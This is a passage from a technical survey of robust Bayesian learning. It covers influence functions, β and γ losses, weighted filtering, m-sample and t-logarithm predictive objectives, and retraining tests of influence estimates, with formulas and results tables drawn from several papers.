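| Squared error | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Random weights | 0.78 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
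| Tukey, k = 4.685 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| β loss, β = 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.92 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The score of the β loss peaks at a residual of 1/√β, or 3.2 for β = 0.1, so moderate outliers have more influence than extreme ones. For normal noise, the β loss is also bounded, and with β = 0.1 the prior would again outweigh the ten readings near 50.

### What robustness costs

A robust loss gives less weight to some good points as well as to bad ones. Statisticians measure how much information this discards by *efficiency*, the variance of the ordinary estimate on clean data divided by the variance of the robust one. According to Gagnon and Desgagné, the usual thresholds for the Huber and Tukey losses give 95% efficiency, and a Student t model with four degrees of freedom gives about 90%. For the β loss and a normal mean, the efficiency is ((1 + 2β)/(1 + β)²)^{3/2}, which is 98.8% for β = 0.1, 84%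 for β = 0.5 and 68% for β = 0.9.

Bias can be worse than lost efficiency because more data do not remove it. Cutting off large scores does not bias the estimate if the noise is symmetric, but it does if the noise is skewed. For example, Marusic and colleagues apply the Huber score to θx − 1 to fit the rate of an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times with a long right tail. If the true rate and the threshold are both 1, the estimate converges to 1.255, even with clean data. They also show that random weights can bias the estimated rate. The bias can be corrected by subtracting the average score under the model at the true parameter value. In their simulation with 1,000 points, the corrected posterior was centred on the true rate. The integral in the β loss makes this kind of correction automatically.

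Futami and colleagues chose the tuning constants β and γ by cross-validation from the range 0.1 to 0.9. If the held-out data contain outliers, cross-validation can give a better score to a model that predicts them. The β loss also depends on the units of measurement. Converting metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, so with β = 0.5 it divides the loss by ten. This has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, and the posterior becomes much wider relative to the quantity measured. Under the log loss, a change of units only adds a constant.

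### Neural networks

Futami and colleagues applied their influence functions to neural networks. They distinguish an outlier in the input x from one in the output y. For regression with normal noise, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a weight w is

$$(y - f(x))\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}$$

where f(x) is the network's prediction. The first factor grows without limit as y moves away. Whether the gradient also grows with x depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. In a linear network, or where a ReLU unit is active, ∂f/∂w can grow in proportion to x. With tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, the gradient stays bounded. The β and γ losses multiply the whole expression by exp{−β(y − f(x))²/2}, or the same factor with γ, which shrinks faster than the other factors grow.

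In binary classification there are only two possible labels, so a wrong label has bounded influence for any given input. An extreme input can still have unbounded influence. For an example labelled 1 in a linear classifier, the gradient is x/(1 + e^{wx+b}). As x increases, this goes to zero if w is positive but grows without limit if w is negative. A normal posterior gives some probability to both signs, so the gradient's average over the posterior is unbounded. The table shows Futami and colleagues' results for the influence on the weights.

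| Network | Regression, log loss | Classification, log loss | β or γ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | unbounded in x and y | unbounded in x | bounded |
| ReLU | unbounded in x and y | unbounded in x | bounded |
| tanh | bounded in x, unbounded in y | bounded in x | bounded |

They add that the influence on the biases, the constants added in each layer, is always bounded. This is wrong for regression with the log loss, because the gradient with respect to the output bias is y − f(x), which can grow without limit. The example with ten readings is in effect a network with only a bias, and the influence on that bias is unbounded.

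Futami and colleagues also analysed a Student t likelihood with the ordinary objective. In a linear model, the influence of an output outlier goes to zero, but that of an input outlier approaches a value proportional to 1/w. They consider this value negligible, though it is not small when w is near zero.

"Bounded" in the table refers to moving x or y alone. If both move far out along the fitted line, the residual stays moderate and the β weight barely shrinks. Suppose that the slope in a linear regression has a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 and that β = 0.1. The average score of a point that stays one unit above the line then peaks at about 118, when the input is about 224. Beyond that input, uncertainty about the slope makes the residuals large enough for the weights to reduce the influence, so the influence is bounded, but at a high value.

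#### Moving one outlier

Futami and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on data from a power plant. They picked one training point and one test point at random, moved the training point's first feature further and further out, and plotted the training point's influence on the test point's expected log-likelihood. With ReLU units, the influence grew without limit under ordinary variational inference but stayed bounded under the β loss with β = 0.1. The same happened when they moved the training point's output instead. The influence also stayed bounded under the β loss when they moved the feature and the output together.

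With tanh units, the influence of a distant input under the β loss levelled off above zero. Futami and colleagues say this is probably because the first layer turns any extreme input into values near ±1. These are ordinary inputs for the next layer, so the model does not assign the point a low probability, and the point's weight stays high.

In a classification task on electrical recordings of the brain (EEG), they measured the effect of wrong labels. They estimated how flipping one training label would change the average test log-likelihood, then averaged over all training points:

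| Activation | Ordinary inference | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1.65 × 10⁻³ | −3.29 × 10⁻⁵ |
| tanh | −2.3 × 10⁻³ | −3.49 × 10⁻⁴ |

The β loss reduced the predicted effect by a factor of 50 with ReLU and about 7 with tanh. Each predicted effect is a derivative multiplied by 1/n. Futami and colleagues did not measure the actual effects by retraining the networks with flipped labels, which would have taken a great deal of computation.

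#### Training on contaminated data

They did train networks on data with many outliers. In a small linear regression with 1,000 clean points, adding 24 points with wrong inputs raised the error of ordinary inference from 0.01 to 0.69, while the error with β = 0.1 stayed at 0.01. In the benchmark tests, they added large random noise to the inputs and outputs of up to 20% of the training data. The table gives the results at 20%, as root-mean-square errors (lower is better) for the first three data sets and percentages of correct classifications for the other three.

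| Data set | Ordinary | β loss | γ loss | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 16.8 | 8.15 | 9.25 | 11.1 |
| Power plant | 9.97 | 4.41 | 4.53 | 4.56 |
| Protein | 6.14 | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.98 |
| Spam | 60.6 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| EEG | 56.0 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| Forest cover | 56.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.4 |

In the power plant regression, the error on clean data was 4.37 with the β loss and 4.41 with ordinary inference. This result is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary inference with a normal likelihood is a weak baseline. In all three regressions, the best alternative to the β loss was a Student t likelihood, which nearly matched it on two of them. The robust divergences have a clearer advantage where no convenient heavy-tailed likelihood exists.

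The β loss did badly on two of the classification tasks. On the EEG data with 20% outliers, the β loss, ordinary inference and the random-weights method all scored 56.0%, probably because all three simply predicted the more common class. On clean EEG data, random weights did best, with 81.3%. On the forest cover data, the β loss scored lower than the γ loss and several other methods at every level of contamination. With 10% outliers, a modified logistic likelihood reached 74.4%, compared with 72.4% for the γ loss and 65.7% for the β loss. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

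The two losses may differ more in classification than in regression because of their corrections. In regression with fixed noise, the correction is constant and the losses are nearly equivalent. In classification, the correction depends on the parameters, so under the β loss an example with negligible weight still affects the fit.

### Weights computed from the data

Under the β loss, a point's weight depends on θ, which makes the loss non-convex and usually rules out an exact formula for the posterior. Newer methods compute each weight from the data before updating θ. The loss can then stay quadratic in θ, so a normal prior still gives a normal posterior.

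The simplest case is filtering, which means updating a posterior one observation at a time. In *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, Duran-Martin (2025) proves that the Kalman filter, the standard method for linear models with normal noise, is not robust to outliers, and that a weighted version is. The weighted filter raises the likelihood of each new observation to the power

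$$W^2 = \frac{1}{1 + r^2/c^2}$$

where r is the error of the prediction made just before the observation arrived, in units of the noise standard deviation. This has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by W², so the update is about as cheap as the ordinary one.

Take the posterior from the ten readings, set c = 3 and add an eleventh reading:

| New reading | Shift in the mean, ordinary update | Shift in the mean, weighted update |
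|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.129 |
| 11 | 0.902 | 0.081 |
| 101 | 9.01 | 0.009 |

Before weighting, the effect of a reading grows in proportion to r, but its weight falls like 1/r², so very distant readings have almost no effect. Because W² depends on the previous prediction, the filter also discounts correct readings after the quantity itself jumps, for example from 1 to 11, and so adapts slowly.

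Altamirano and colleagues used data-dependent weights in Gaussian process regression and measured a point's influence by KL divergence. With suitable weights, this influence is bounded and the posterior still has an exact formula.

Bharti and colleagues extend the approach to simulators, which many sciences use to generate data for any θ even though nobody can write down the likelihood. *Neural likelihood estimation* trains a network on simulated data to approximate the likelihood, then applies Bayes' rule. Bharti and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the resulting posterior has an unbounded influence function. The method therefore remains sensitive to outliers, as the log loss is, even though the simulated training data are clean.

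Their alternative, *weighted score matching*, compares how steeply the log densities of the model and the data change with x. This avoids the normalising constant, because a constant has no slope. The comparison at each observation has the weight w(x)², where

$$w(x) = \big(1 + \|x - \nu\|^2\big)^{-1/\zeta}$$

Here ν is an outlier-resistant estimate of the centre of the data, the distance takes the spread of the data into account, and a smaller ζ discounts distant points more strongly. The influence is bounded if w falls fast enough to offset the growth of the network's slopes. For networks that output a mixture of normal distributions, any ζ up to 2 is enough. For masked autoregressive flows, which build a density by transforming a normal distribution step by step, the proof requires ζ to be at most 1. Most earlier work used ζ = 2. The loss can still grow quickly for distant values of θ,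 so the prior must have light tails, like those of a normal distribution.

In an illustration by Bharti and colleagues, 10% of the observations are outliers on one side. They badly distort the ordinary estimates of the distribution's scale and skewness, but the weighted posterior stays near the true values. However, weights based on distance from the centre also discount genuine data that form a second, distant cluster.

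### Bounded influence and prediction error

A bounded influence function limits how far a tiny amount of contamination can move the posterior, whereas the breakdown point measures how much contamination a method can tolerate. Neither determines how well the method predicts, since a method that ignored its data would have an influence function of zero but predict poorly.

*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of a series that switches between regimes. The model can add a new regime whenever the existing ones fit badly. A weighted filter bounds the influence of a single observation on each regime's parameters. But a large enough outlier still causes the model to create a new regime, because a new regime has a wide prior and so assigns the outlier a higher probability than the established ones do. Yiu and colleagues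 prove that the influence on the sequence of regimes, and therefore on the full posterior, remains unbounded. Allowing a switch only after a batch of several observations bounds the influence on both.

They compared the three versions by the root-mean-square error of one-step-ahead predictions:

| Version | Synthetic data | Electricity demand | Stock order flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 101.7 | 0.57 | 0.620 |
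| Weighted filter only | 103.8 | 0.63 | 0.623 |
| Weighted filter and batches | 46.1 | 0.47 | 0.616 |

The weighted filter alone slightly increased the average error on all three data sets. In the synthetic data, 1% of the observations were extreme outliers, and both the plain and filter-only versions created more than 30 false regimes where only three existed. Batching more than halved the error on the synthetic data, though it detected real changes there about three steps late. It also helped on the electricity data. For order flow, the differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, and tuning gave a batch size of one, which turns batching off.

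These results fit the theory, since the clear gains came only when the influence on the full posterior was bounded. But the theorem doesn't predict whether there will be a gain or how large it will be. Yiu and colleagues list as a limitation that nobody has yet worked out the precise relationship between bounded posterior influence and predictive performance.

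## What changes when the objective scores the averaged prediction?

All the losses discussed so far score one parameter value at a time. Ordinary Bayes computes each model's log loss on a training point and averages these losses over the posterior. To predict, however, it averages the models' predictions, and training never measures the loss of that average. This matters a lot only if no single model fits the data well.

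### Why Bayes settles on one model

Suppose an instrument's noise has variance 4, but the model N(θ, 1) assumes a variance of 1. Lai, Linero and Yao (2024), in *Predictive variational inference*, use this case with a true mean of zero. Let q be N(0, s²). With plenty of data, the average log loss is ½(4 + s²) plus a constant, which is lowest at s² = 0. The averaged prediction is N(0, 1 + s²), and its own log loss, apart from a constant, is

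$$\tfrac12\log(1+s^2) + \frac{4}{2(1+s^2)}$$

The expected log loss of the averaged prediction is lowest at s² = 3, where the prediction has variance 4 and matches the data exactly. Ordinary Bayes converges to s² = 0, where this loss is 0.807 nats higher per new reading. More data doesn't help, because the prior penalty has weight 1/n and fades, leaving only the average log loss, which is lowest at s² = 0.

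Masegosa (2019) explains why this happens in general in *Learning under Model Misspecification*. The average log loss is linear in q, so a point mass on the best single model always minimises it. Masegosa proves that this point mass also predicts best if and only if no average of models beats the best single one. A correctly specified model meets this condition, and so do some misspecified ones.

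### The m-sample loss

The obvious alternative is to minimise −log p_q(x), where p_q(x) = E_q[p(x | θ)] is the averaged prediction. This requires an integral inside a logarithm, which rarely has a formula. Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC$^m$-Bayes*, replace the integral with an average over m models drawn independently from q:

$$R^m(q,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\Big[-\log \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(x\mid\theta_j)\Big]$$

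With m = 1 this is the ordinary expected log loss. As m grows, the inner average approaches p_q(x), so under mild conditions the loss approaches −log p_q(x). In between, it never rises with m:

$$-\log p_q(x) \le R^m(q,x) \le R^{m-1}(q,x) \le \dots \le R^1(q,x)$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Leaving out each of m predictions in turn gives m smaller averages, whose mean is the average of all m predictions. The log of the full average is therefore at least the mean of the logs of the smaller averages. Taking expectations shows that the expected loss cannot increase as m grows. In the earlier example, where three equally likely models give an outcome probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the loss is 3.30 for m = 1, 2.34 for m = 2, 1.99 for m = 3 and 1.61 in the limit.

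The expectation in R^m is outside the log, so drawing the m models at random gives unbiased gradients of R^m. In code, the change can be a single line that takes the log of an average instead of the average of the logs. But for finite m, the method minimises an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues (2024) object in *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* that approximating the log of an integral by sampling can introduce a large bias.

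Morningstar and colleagues add a KL penalty to the training loss and derive a PAC-Bayes (probably approximately correct Bayes) bound. With high probability, the loss of the averaged prediction on new data is at most the penalised training loss plus a term that does not depend on q.

The experiments tested the objective on three regressions with 10,000 training points each, using a small network whose noise model was wrong. The table gives the KL divergence from the true distribution to the learned prediction. Masegosa's method, in the middle column, subtracts a variance term from the ordinary loss to reward disagreement among the models.

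| What the model gets wrong | Ordinary objective | Masegosa's objective | m-sample objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance too small | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Response has two branches | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

The ordinary objective still did poorly with a more flexible posterior. On the two-branch data, a mixture of normals gave 14.19 with the ordinary objective and 0.63 with the m-sample one. Morningstar and colleagues also trained networks to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half. Predictions improved quickly as m rose, then levelled off or got worse as m approached the number of images in a training batch. They suggest noisy gradients as one possible cause.

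### Fitting the outliers as well

Scoring the averaged prediction lets the ensemble fit the data better, including the bad data. Suppose ten readings are close to 1 and a stray reading is 11, with unit noise. If we ignore the prior penalty and let the ensemble put weight 1 − w on θ = 1 and w on θ = 11, the total loss of the averaged prediction is −10 log(1 − w) − log w, apart from constants. This is lowest at w = 1/11, the share of bad readings, so the ensemble reproduces the contaminated distribution.

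The false second peak does less harm than ordinary Bayes does with the same data. Without the prior, the peak adds about 0.095 nats to the log loss per clean reading. Ordinary Bayes, also without the prior, centers its prediction on the average of all eleven readings, about 1.91, which adds about 0.413 nats. But the ensemble now predicts a reading near 11 about one time in eleven, and more data with the same contamination would only reinforce this. The problem comes from the log loss, which grows without bound as the probability the ensemble gives the outlier approaches zero.

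### The robust version

Zecchin and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm in the m-sample loss with the *t-logarithm*:

$$\log_t(x) = \frac{x^{1-t}-1}{1-t}, \qquad 0 \le t < 1$$

It approaches the ordinary logarithm as t approaches 1. For smaller t, the loss −log_t p can never exceed 1/(1 − t), which is 10 for t = 0.9 and 2 for t = 0.5. The full objective is

$$J(q) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\Big[-\log_t\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(x_i\mid\theta_j)\Big] + \frac{m}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

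The parameter m controls how much the method can gain from averaging, and t controls how strongly it discounts improbable points. The penalty includes a factor of m because the PAC-Bayes argument compares m independent draws from q with m from the prior, which multiplies the KL divergence for a single draw by m. Keeping the prior's usual weight of 1/n therefore requires λ = mn. Setting m = 1, t = 1 and λ = n recovers ordinary Bayes.

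Zecchin and colleagues prove a bound for clean data even though the training data are contaminated. If no model's density ever exceeds C, then with high probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[-\log_t p_q(x)] \le \frac{J(q)+\psi}{1-\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\log_t C$$

where ψ does not depend on q. The proof writes the clean distribution as the contaminated one minus the outliers' share, then uses the fact that log_t p is at most log_t C on the outliers. The last term does not shrink as the data grow. It isn't always a penalty, though. In classification C is 1, so the term is zero, and for unit normal noise with t = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 it is −0.082. Contamination also enters through J, which includes the loss on the outliers themselves.

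The guarantee holds only for the log_t loss. Zecchin and colleagues show this with a distribution that puts probability 1 − 1/k on one outcome and spreads the rest evenly over 2^(k²) others. These rare outcomes add at most 1/(k(1 − t)) to the best possible log_t loss, but about k log 2 to the best possible log loss. As k grows, the first amount goes to zero and the second goes to infinity.

### What the robust objective fits

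With unlimited data and m → ∞, the ordinary log loss makes the averaged prediction match the contaminated data distribution P as closely as it can. The log_t loss has a different target. Minimising E_P[−log_t p(x)] over all densities p gives

$$p(x) \propto P(x)^{1/t}$$

This is an *escort distribution*, a density raised to a power and rescaled. The power here is 1/t, which is greater than 1, so common values become more common and rare values rarer. Zecchin and colleagues define the escort with the power t and say that the method fits the escort of order t, but their divergence gives 1/t. The power t would make the outliers more prominent, which is the opposite of what they want.

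In the example with the stray reading, good and bad readings occur in the ratio 10 to 1. With t = 0.5, the ratio of their weights in the prediction becomes 100 to 1, so the weight on the false peak falls from 1/11 (about 9%) to 1/101 (about 1%). With t = 0.9, it falls only to about 7%.

The escort distorts clean data in the same way. If 70% of genuine readings come from one group and 30% from another of equal width, t = 0.5 turns the shares into 84% and 16%. It also halves the variance of any normal distribution. In the example by Lai and colleagues, where the data have variance 4, the best prediction under t = 0.5 has variance 2 and adds 0.153 nats of log loss per reading. With t = 0.25, the target variance is 1. The ensemble then collapses onto a single model, as ordinary Bayes does, and averaging no longer helps.

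### The influence of one point

The influence theorem of Zecchin and colleagues is the implicit-function formula with the robust m-sample loss in it, apart from the sign error noted earlier. As m → ∞, the gradient of the loss at z, which is the only part that depends on where z lies, is

$$-\,p_q(z)^{1-t}\;\nabla_\phi\log p_q(z)$$

The second factor is the ordinary score of the averaged prediction, and the first factor shrinks this score when z has low probability under the ensemble. For q = N(φ, 1) and noise with unit variance, the averaged prediction is N(φ, 2). The table lists the size of the gradient at several distances between z and φ.

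| t | Distance 2 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.797 | 1.18 | 0.362 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.058 | 0.00001 |

For t = 0.5, the gradient reaches its maximum of 0.322 at distance 2. In general the maximum is at distance √(2/(1 − t)), so moderate outliers still have considerable influence when t is near 1.

With t = 1, the gradient is half as large as under ordinary Bayes (2.5 instead of 5 at distance 5). This gives little protection, because the curvature is also half as large and the influence function divides the gradient by the curvature. Suppose the ten readings are all very close to 1, with the N(0, 10) prior at its usual weight. The influence of a stray reading of 11 on φ is then 9.80, compared with 9.90 for ordinary Bayes. If the variance of q is also free, scoring the average lets outliers affect it too. The gradient with respect to the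 variance is −2.88 at distance 5 and −12.3 at distance 10, so a distant point pushes strongly toward a wider posterior. Under ordinary Bayes with normal noise, the variance doesn't depend on the location of z.

With t = 0.5, the influence on φ has a maximum of 1.13 at z = 2.96, and is −0.035 at z = 11. At that distance the stray reading barely moves φ directly, but it reduces the weight on the good readings, so the prior shifts φ slightly towards zero.

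Zecchin and colleagues plot the size of the gradient at z for this one-parameter family, but do not prove that the whole influence function is bounded. The theorem by Marusic and colleagues does not prove this either, because it covers losses that score single models. A proof would still need a bound on the gradient that holds for every z and an invertible Hessian at the clean optimum.

The bound on the gradient follows from Hölder's inequality. Write s(θ) = ∇_φ log q_φ(θ), so that ∇p_q(z) = E_q[p(z | θ) s(θ)]. If densities never exceed C, then

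$$\big\|p_q(z)^{-t}\,\nabla_\phi p_q(z)\big\| \le C^{1-t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\|s(\theta)\|^{1/(1-t)}\Big)^{1-t}$$

The right side does not depend on z, and it is finite for any t < 1 if q is normal with positive variances. In the example with t = 0.5, it equals 0.63, about twice the true maximum.

The Hessian's conditioning is harder to guarantee. Lai and colleagues note that the best predictive posterior may not be unique. If both the location and the noise scale of a normal model can vary across the ensemble, more spread in one can offset less in the other without changing the prediction. The prior penalty usually breaks such ties, so the Hessian may be invertible but nearly singular. The influence on φ could then be very large along a direction that hardly affects the predictions.

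### Experiments

Yiu and colleagues suggest linking bounded influence to accurate prediction by trying to prove that the change in prediction error is at most a constant times the square root of the posterior influence. So far, the evidence for this link comes from experiments.

#### Five data points

Zecchin and colleagues drew five points from a mixture of two normal distributions with means 2 and −2, contaminated by outliers near −8. One of the five was an outlier. The model was a single normal with unit variance, and the prior was N(0, 9). They measured the total variation distance between the prediction and the clean distribution:

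| Models averaged in the loss | t = 1 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| m = 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Going from ordinary Bayes to m = 10 and t = 0.5 reduces the distance from 0.59 to 0.19. The paper's appendix shows that m = 1 does as well once t is 0.5 or lower, so this improvement doesn't require averaging. The main text reports only m = 10 for the robust loss.

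The prior probably explains much of this result. Its prediction, N(0, 10), uses no data and is already at a distance of about 0.22. With five points and a loss capped at 2, the posterior can't move very far from the prior. So this example is a good illustration of the method but weak evidence that the method learns well from contaminated data.

#### A regression with two branches

In the second experiment, each clean response was equally likely to follow a curve or its mirror image. The outliers, 10% of the data, had responses near zero at every input. A network with normal noise can only predict one value per input, so ordinary Bayes predicts roughly the average of the two curves, where there are few clean data. With m = 20, the ensemble covered both curves, but with t = 1 it also covered the outliers.

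| Training data | t | Distance from the clean distribution (× 10⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1.38 |
| 10% outliers | 1 | 2.15 |
| 10% outliers | 0.9 | 1.88 |
| 10% outliers | 0.8 | 1.79 |

Zecchin and colleagues say that t = 0.8 almost completely suppresses the outliers, but by their own distance measure, it undoes a little under half of the damage. The escort may cause the rest by distorting the two genuine branches.

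#### Images with random labels

For classification, they used three image data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), letters and digits (Extended MNIST), and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They randomly changed 30% of the training labels and tested on clean images. The networks were kept small so that no single one could fit well. They compared against a robust loss on single models (m = 1) and against *deep ensembles*, which train ten networks separately and average their predictions.

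With m = 10 and a suitable t, the method was more accurate than either alternative on all three data sets. It was also much better calibrated than deep ensembles, meaning its confidence was closer to its accuracy. On MNIST, its predictions were underconfident at t = 1, overconfident at t = 0, and about calibrated at t = 0.5.

The escort distribution explains this pattern. Suppose the 30% of changed labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits. A model that fits the training labels perfectly then gives the correct digit a probability of 0.70, which is too low for clean images. Setting t = 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, which raises the correct digit's probability to 0.98. As t approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, however often the network is wrong.

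On CIFAR-10, Zecchin and colleagues also compared how well the trained ensemble fitted good and bad training examples. With t = 1, the two groups had similar likelihoods. With t = 0.7, the ensemble fitted the good examples better and largely failed to fit the bad ones.

#### House prices

The fourth experiment predicted California house prices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the contaminated training sets, up to 30% of the prices were replaced with random values in that range. The model's noise variance was 0.1, so a bad price could be at most about three standard deviations from any prediction between 0 and 1, which makes these outliers moderate. On clean training data, t = 1 gave the best test log-likelihood, and averaging beat both single models and deep ensembles. On contaminated data, a well-chosen t below 1 kept performance close to its level on clean data.

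The classification and housing experiments set the inverse temperature to 0.1. In the published objective with m = 10, that would multiply the KL penalty by 100, and the data would have almost no effect. *Robust Bayesian Learning for Reliable Wireless AI* (Zecchin, 2022) instead multiplies the penalty by the parameter, so a value of 0.1 gives the prior little weight. The experiments probably used this form.

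#### Wrong priors and radio signals

Zecchin and colleagues also tried shifting the prior mean of the housing network's weights away from zero. Predictions got worse as the shift grew, but more slowly with a Rényi divergence of order 0.5 in place of the KL penalty, especially when m = 10. Changing the penalty leaves the gradient of the loss at z bounded, though it changes the Hessian and the clean optimum.

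The slides also report tests on wireless communication. In one, a network learned to identify how radio signals were encoded from training data in which interference had affected 30% of the samples. Averaging four models improved accuracy, and setting t below 1 improved calibration. In another, 20% of the training data for a radio channel simulator came from the wrong kind of channel. Lowering t made the simulated channels more realistic.

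### Choosing t

No single value of t was best across these experiments. Zecchin and colleagues suggest choosing it with validation data and leave an automatic rule to future work. They report that the best t for house prices increases with the fraction of outliers. This can't be true over the whole range, since the best value without outliers was already 1, the largest they tried. The theory also suggests that the best t should fall as outliers increase, because more outliers call for a stronger discount.

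Validation for choosing t works best with log loss on a held-out set of carefully checked examples, which can be small. If the held-out data contain the same outliers as the training data, a model that also predicts the outliers gets a lower log loss, so validation tends to select t = 1. Comparing log_t losses across values of t doesn't work either, because changing t changes the scale of the loss.

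On clean data, lowering t adds an error that more data does not remove, because the escort remains the target. The error is small if the model is correct. With unit normal noise, for instance, no averaged prediction can be narrower than the noise, so the ensemble concentrates on the right value of θ. The error is larger in the cases that averaging is meant for, where the posterior needs a wide spread or several peaks to match the data.

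### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, drop the restriction to a convenient family and study the limit m → ∞ directly. They minimise the score of the averaged prediction plus a KL penalty over all distributions q. They prove that if some average of models beats the best single model, the minimiser predicts strictly better than the corresponding Gibbs posterior with enough data. If the model is correct, any disadvantage shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/√n under their main conditions.

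Such a posterior can show how the model fails. On data from 5,988 golf putts, the ordinary posterior for the effect of distance had a single narrow peak, whereas the predictively oriented one had two peaks. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But an outlier could also create a second peak, as in the example with the stray reading.

They leave the behaviour under Huber contamination as an open question. They expect bounded scores to recover nearly the same posterior as clean data would, and the log score to behave completely differently. Shen and colleagues had already used one bounded score, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two distributions through a kernel, a measure of similarity between data points. With a typical kernel, a point far from everything the model can produce has almost no similarity to any of it, so moving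 the point further away changes almost nothing. Shen and colleagues argue from this that the method is robust, without deriving an influence function.

An exact influence formula is difficult here because the posterior has no explicit density, and the simple covariance formula does not apply to a loss that is nonlinear in q. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, get around this by working with m copies of the parameter at once. For the log score and a penalty of KL/λ, their approximation is

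$$q(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m) \propto \prod_{i=1}^n\Big\{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(x_i\mid\theta_j)\Big\}^{m\lambda/n}\prod_{j=1}^m\pi(\theta_j)$$

Under the paper's conditions, the distribution for any one copy approaches the exact posterior, and the KL divergence between them shrinks like λ/m. On crime data from 85 regions of France, m = 16 was enough to predict significantly better than ordinary Bayes.

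Neither of these two papers gives an influence function in its main text, but the second makes one easy to write down. The joint distribution of the m copies has the Gibbs form, so the covariance identity applies to it. If S(z) is the score of the averaged prediction of the m copies at z, and S_n is its average over the training data, the influence on the average of any function f is

$$m\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f,\;S_n - S(z)\big)$$

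If the score always lies within a range of width B, the influence is at most mλB times the posterior standard deviation of f, wherever z is. MMD with a bounded kernel meets this condition, as does the log_t loss if the model's density is bounded, but the log score does not. This bound grows with m, so it does not prove that the influence stays bounded for the exact posterior, where m is infinite.

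## Do the predicted influences match real retraining?

An influence function predicts the effect of changing the data and retraining, so it can be tested by retraining and comparing the results. In a *leave-one-out* test, the experimenter deletes one training point, retrains, and measures the change in some quantity, usually the loss on a test point. The experimenter repeats this for many training points and correlates the measured changes with the predicted ones. Most published tests use ordinary neural networks, where training produces one set of weights instead of a posterior, and they delete points instead of adding contaminated ones.

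Predicted influences can fail to match retraining for several reasons. The software may compute the derivative inaccurately because a solver stopped early or a sampler made too few draws. The derivative may be accurate but still predict the effect of a finite change poorly. Or the retraining procedure may differ from the one the formula describes. More computation reduces only the first of these errors.

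### From close agreement to fragility

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions into mainstream machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, they deleted the 500 most influential training points one at a time and retrained, and the predicted changes closely matched the real ones. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and needed damping. To save time, they restarted each retraining from the trained weights. The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential points.

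A third experiment shows that the derivative itself can cause errors. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, whose loss has a kink and no curvature on either side of it, and the formula greatly overestimated the influence of individual points. When they replaced the kink with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only, the predicted influences had a correlation of 0.95 with those from real retraining.

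Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and got much less encouraging results. The table gives their rank correlations for the 40 most influential training points, using the test image with the highest loss. All these networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
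|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The estimates get worse as the networks get deeper. For the small network, the correlations also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues tested training points of low influence instead of the most influential ones.

They also trained a tiny network on measurements of iris flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Since the Hessian was exact, a bad solver can't explain these low correlations. Weight decay doesn't always help. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.42 with it and 0.69 without it.

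On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the measurements were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes through the data, without deleting anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of deleting one image.

### What the formula approximates

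Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Two are errors in the usual sense: the linear solver is inexact, and the derivative is only a linear approximation. The other three are differences between the retraining experiment and the calculation:

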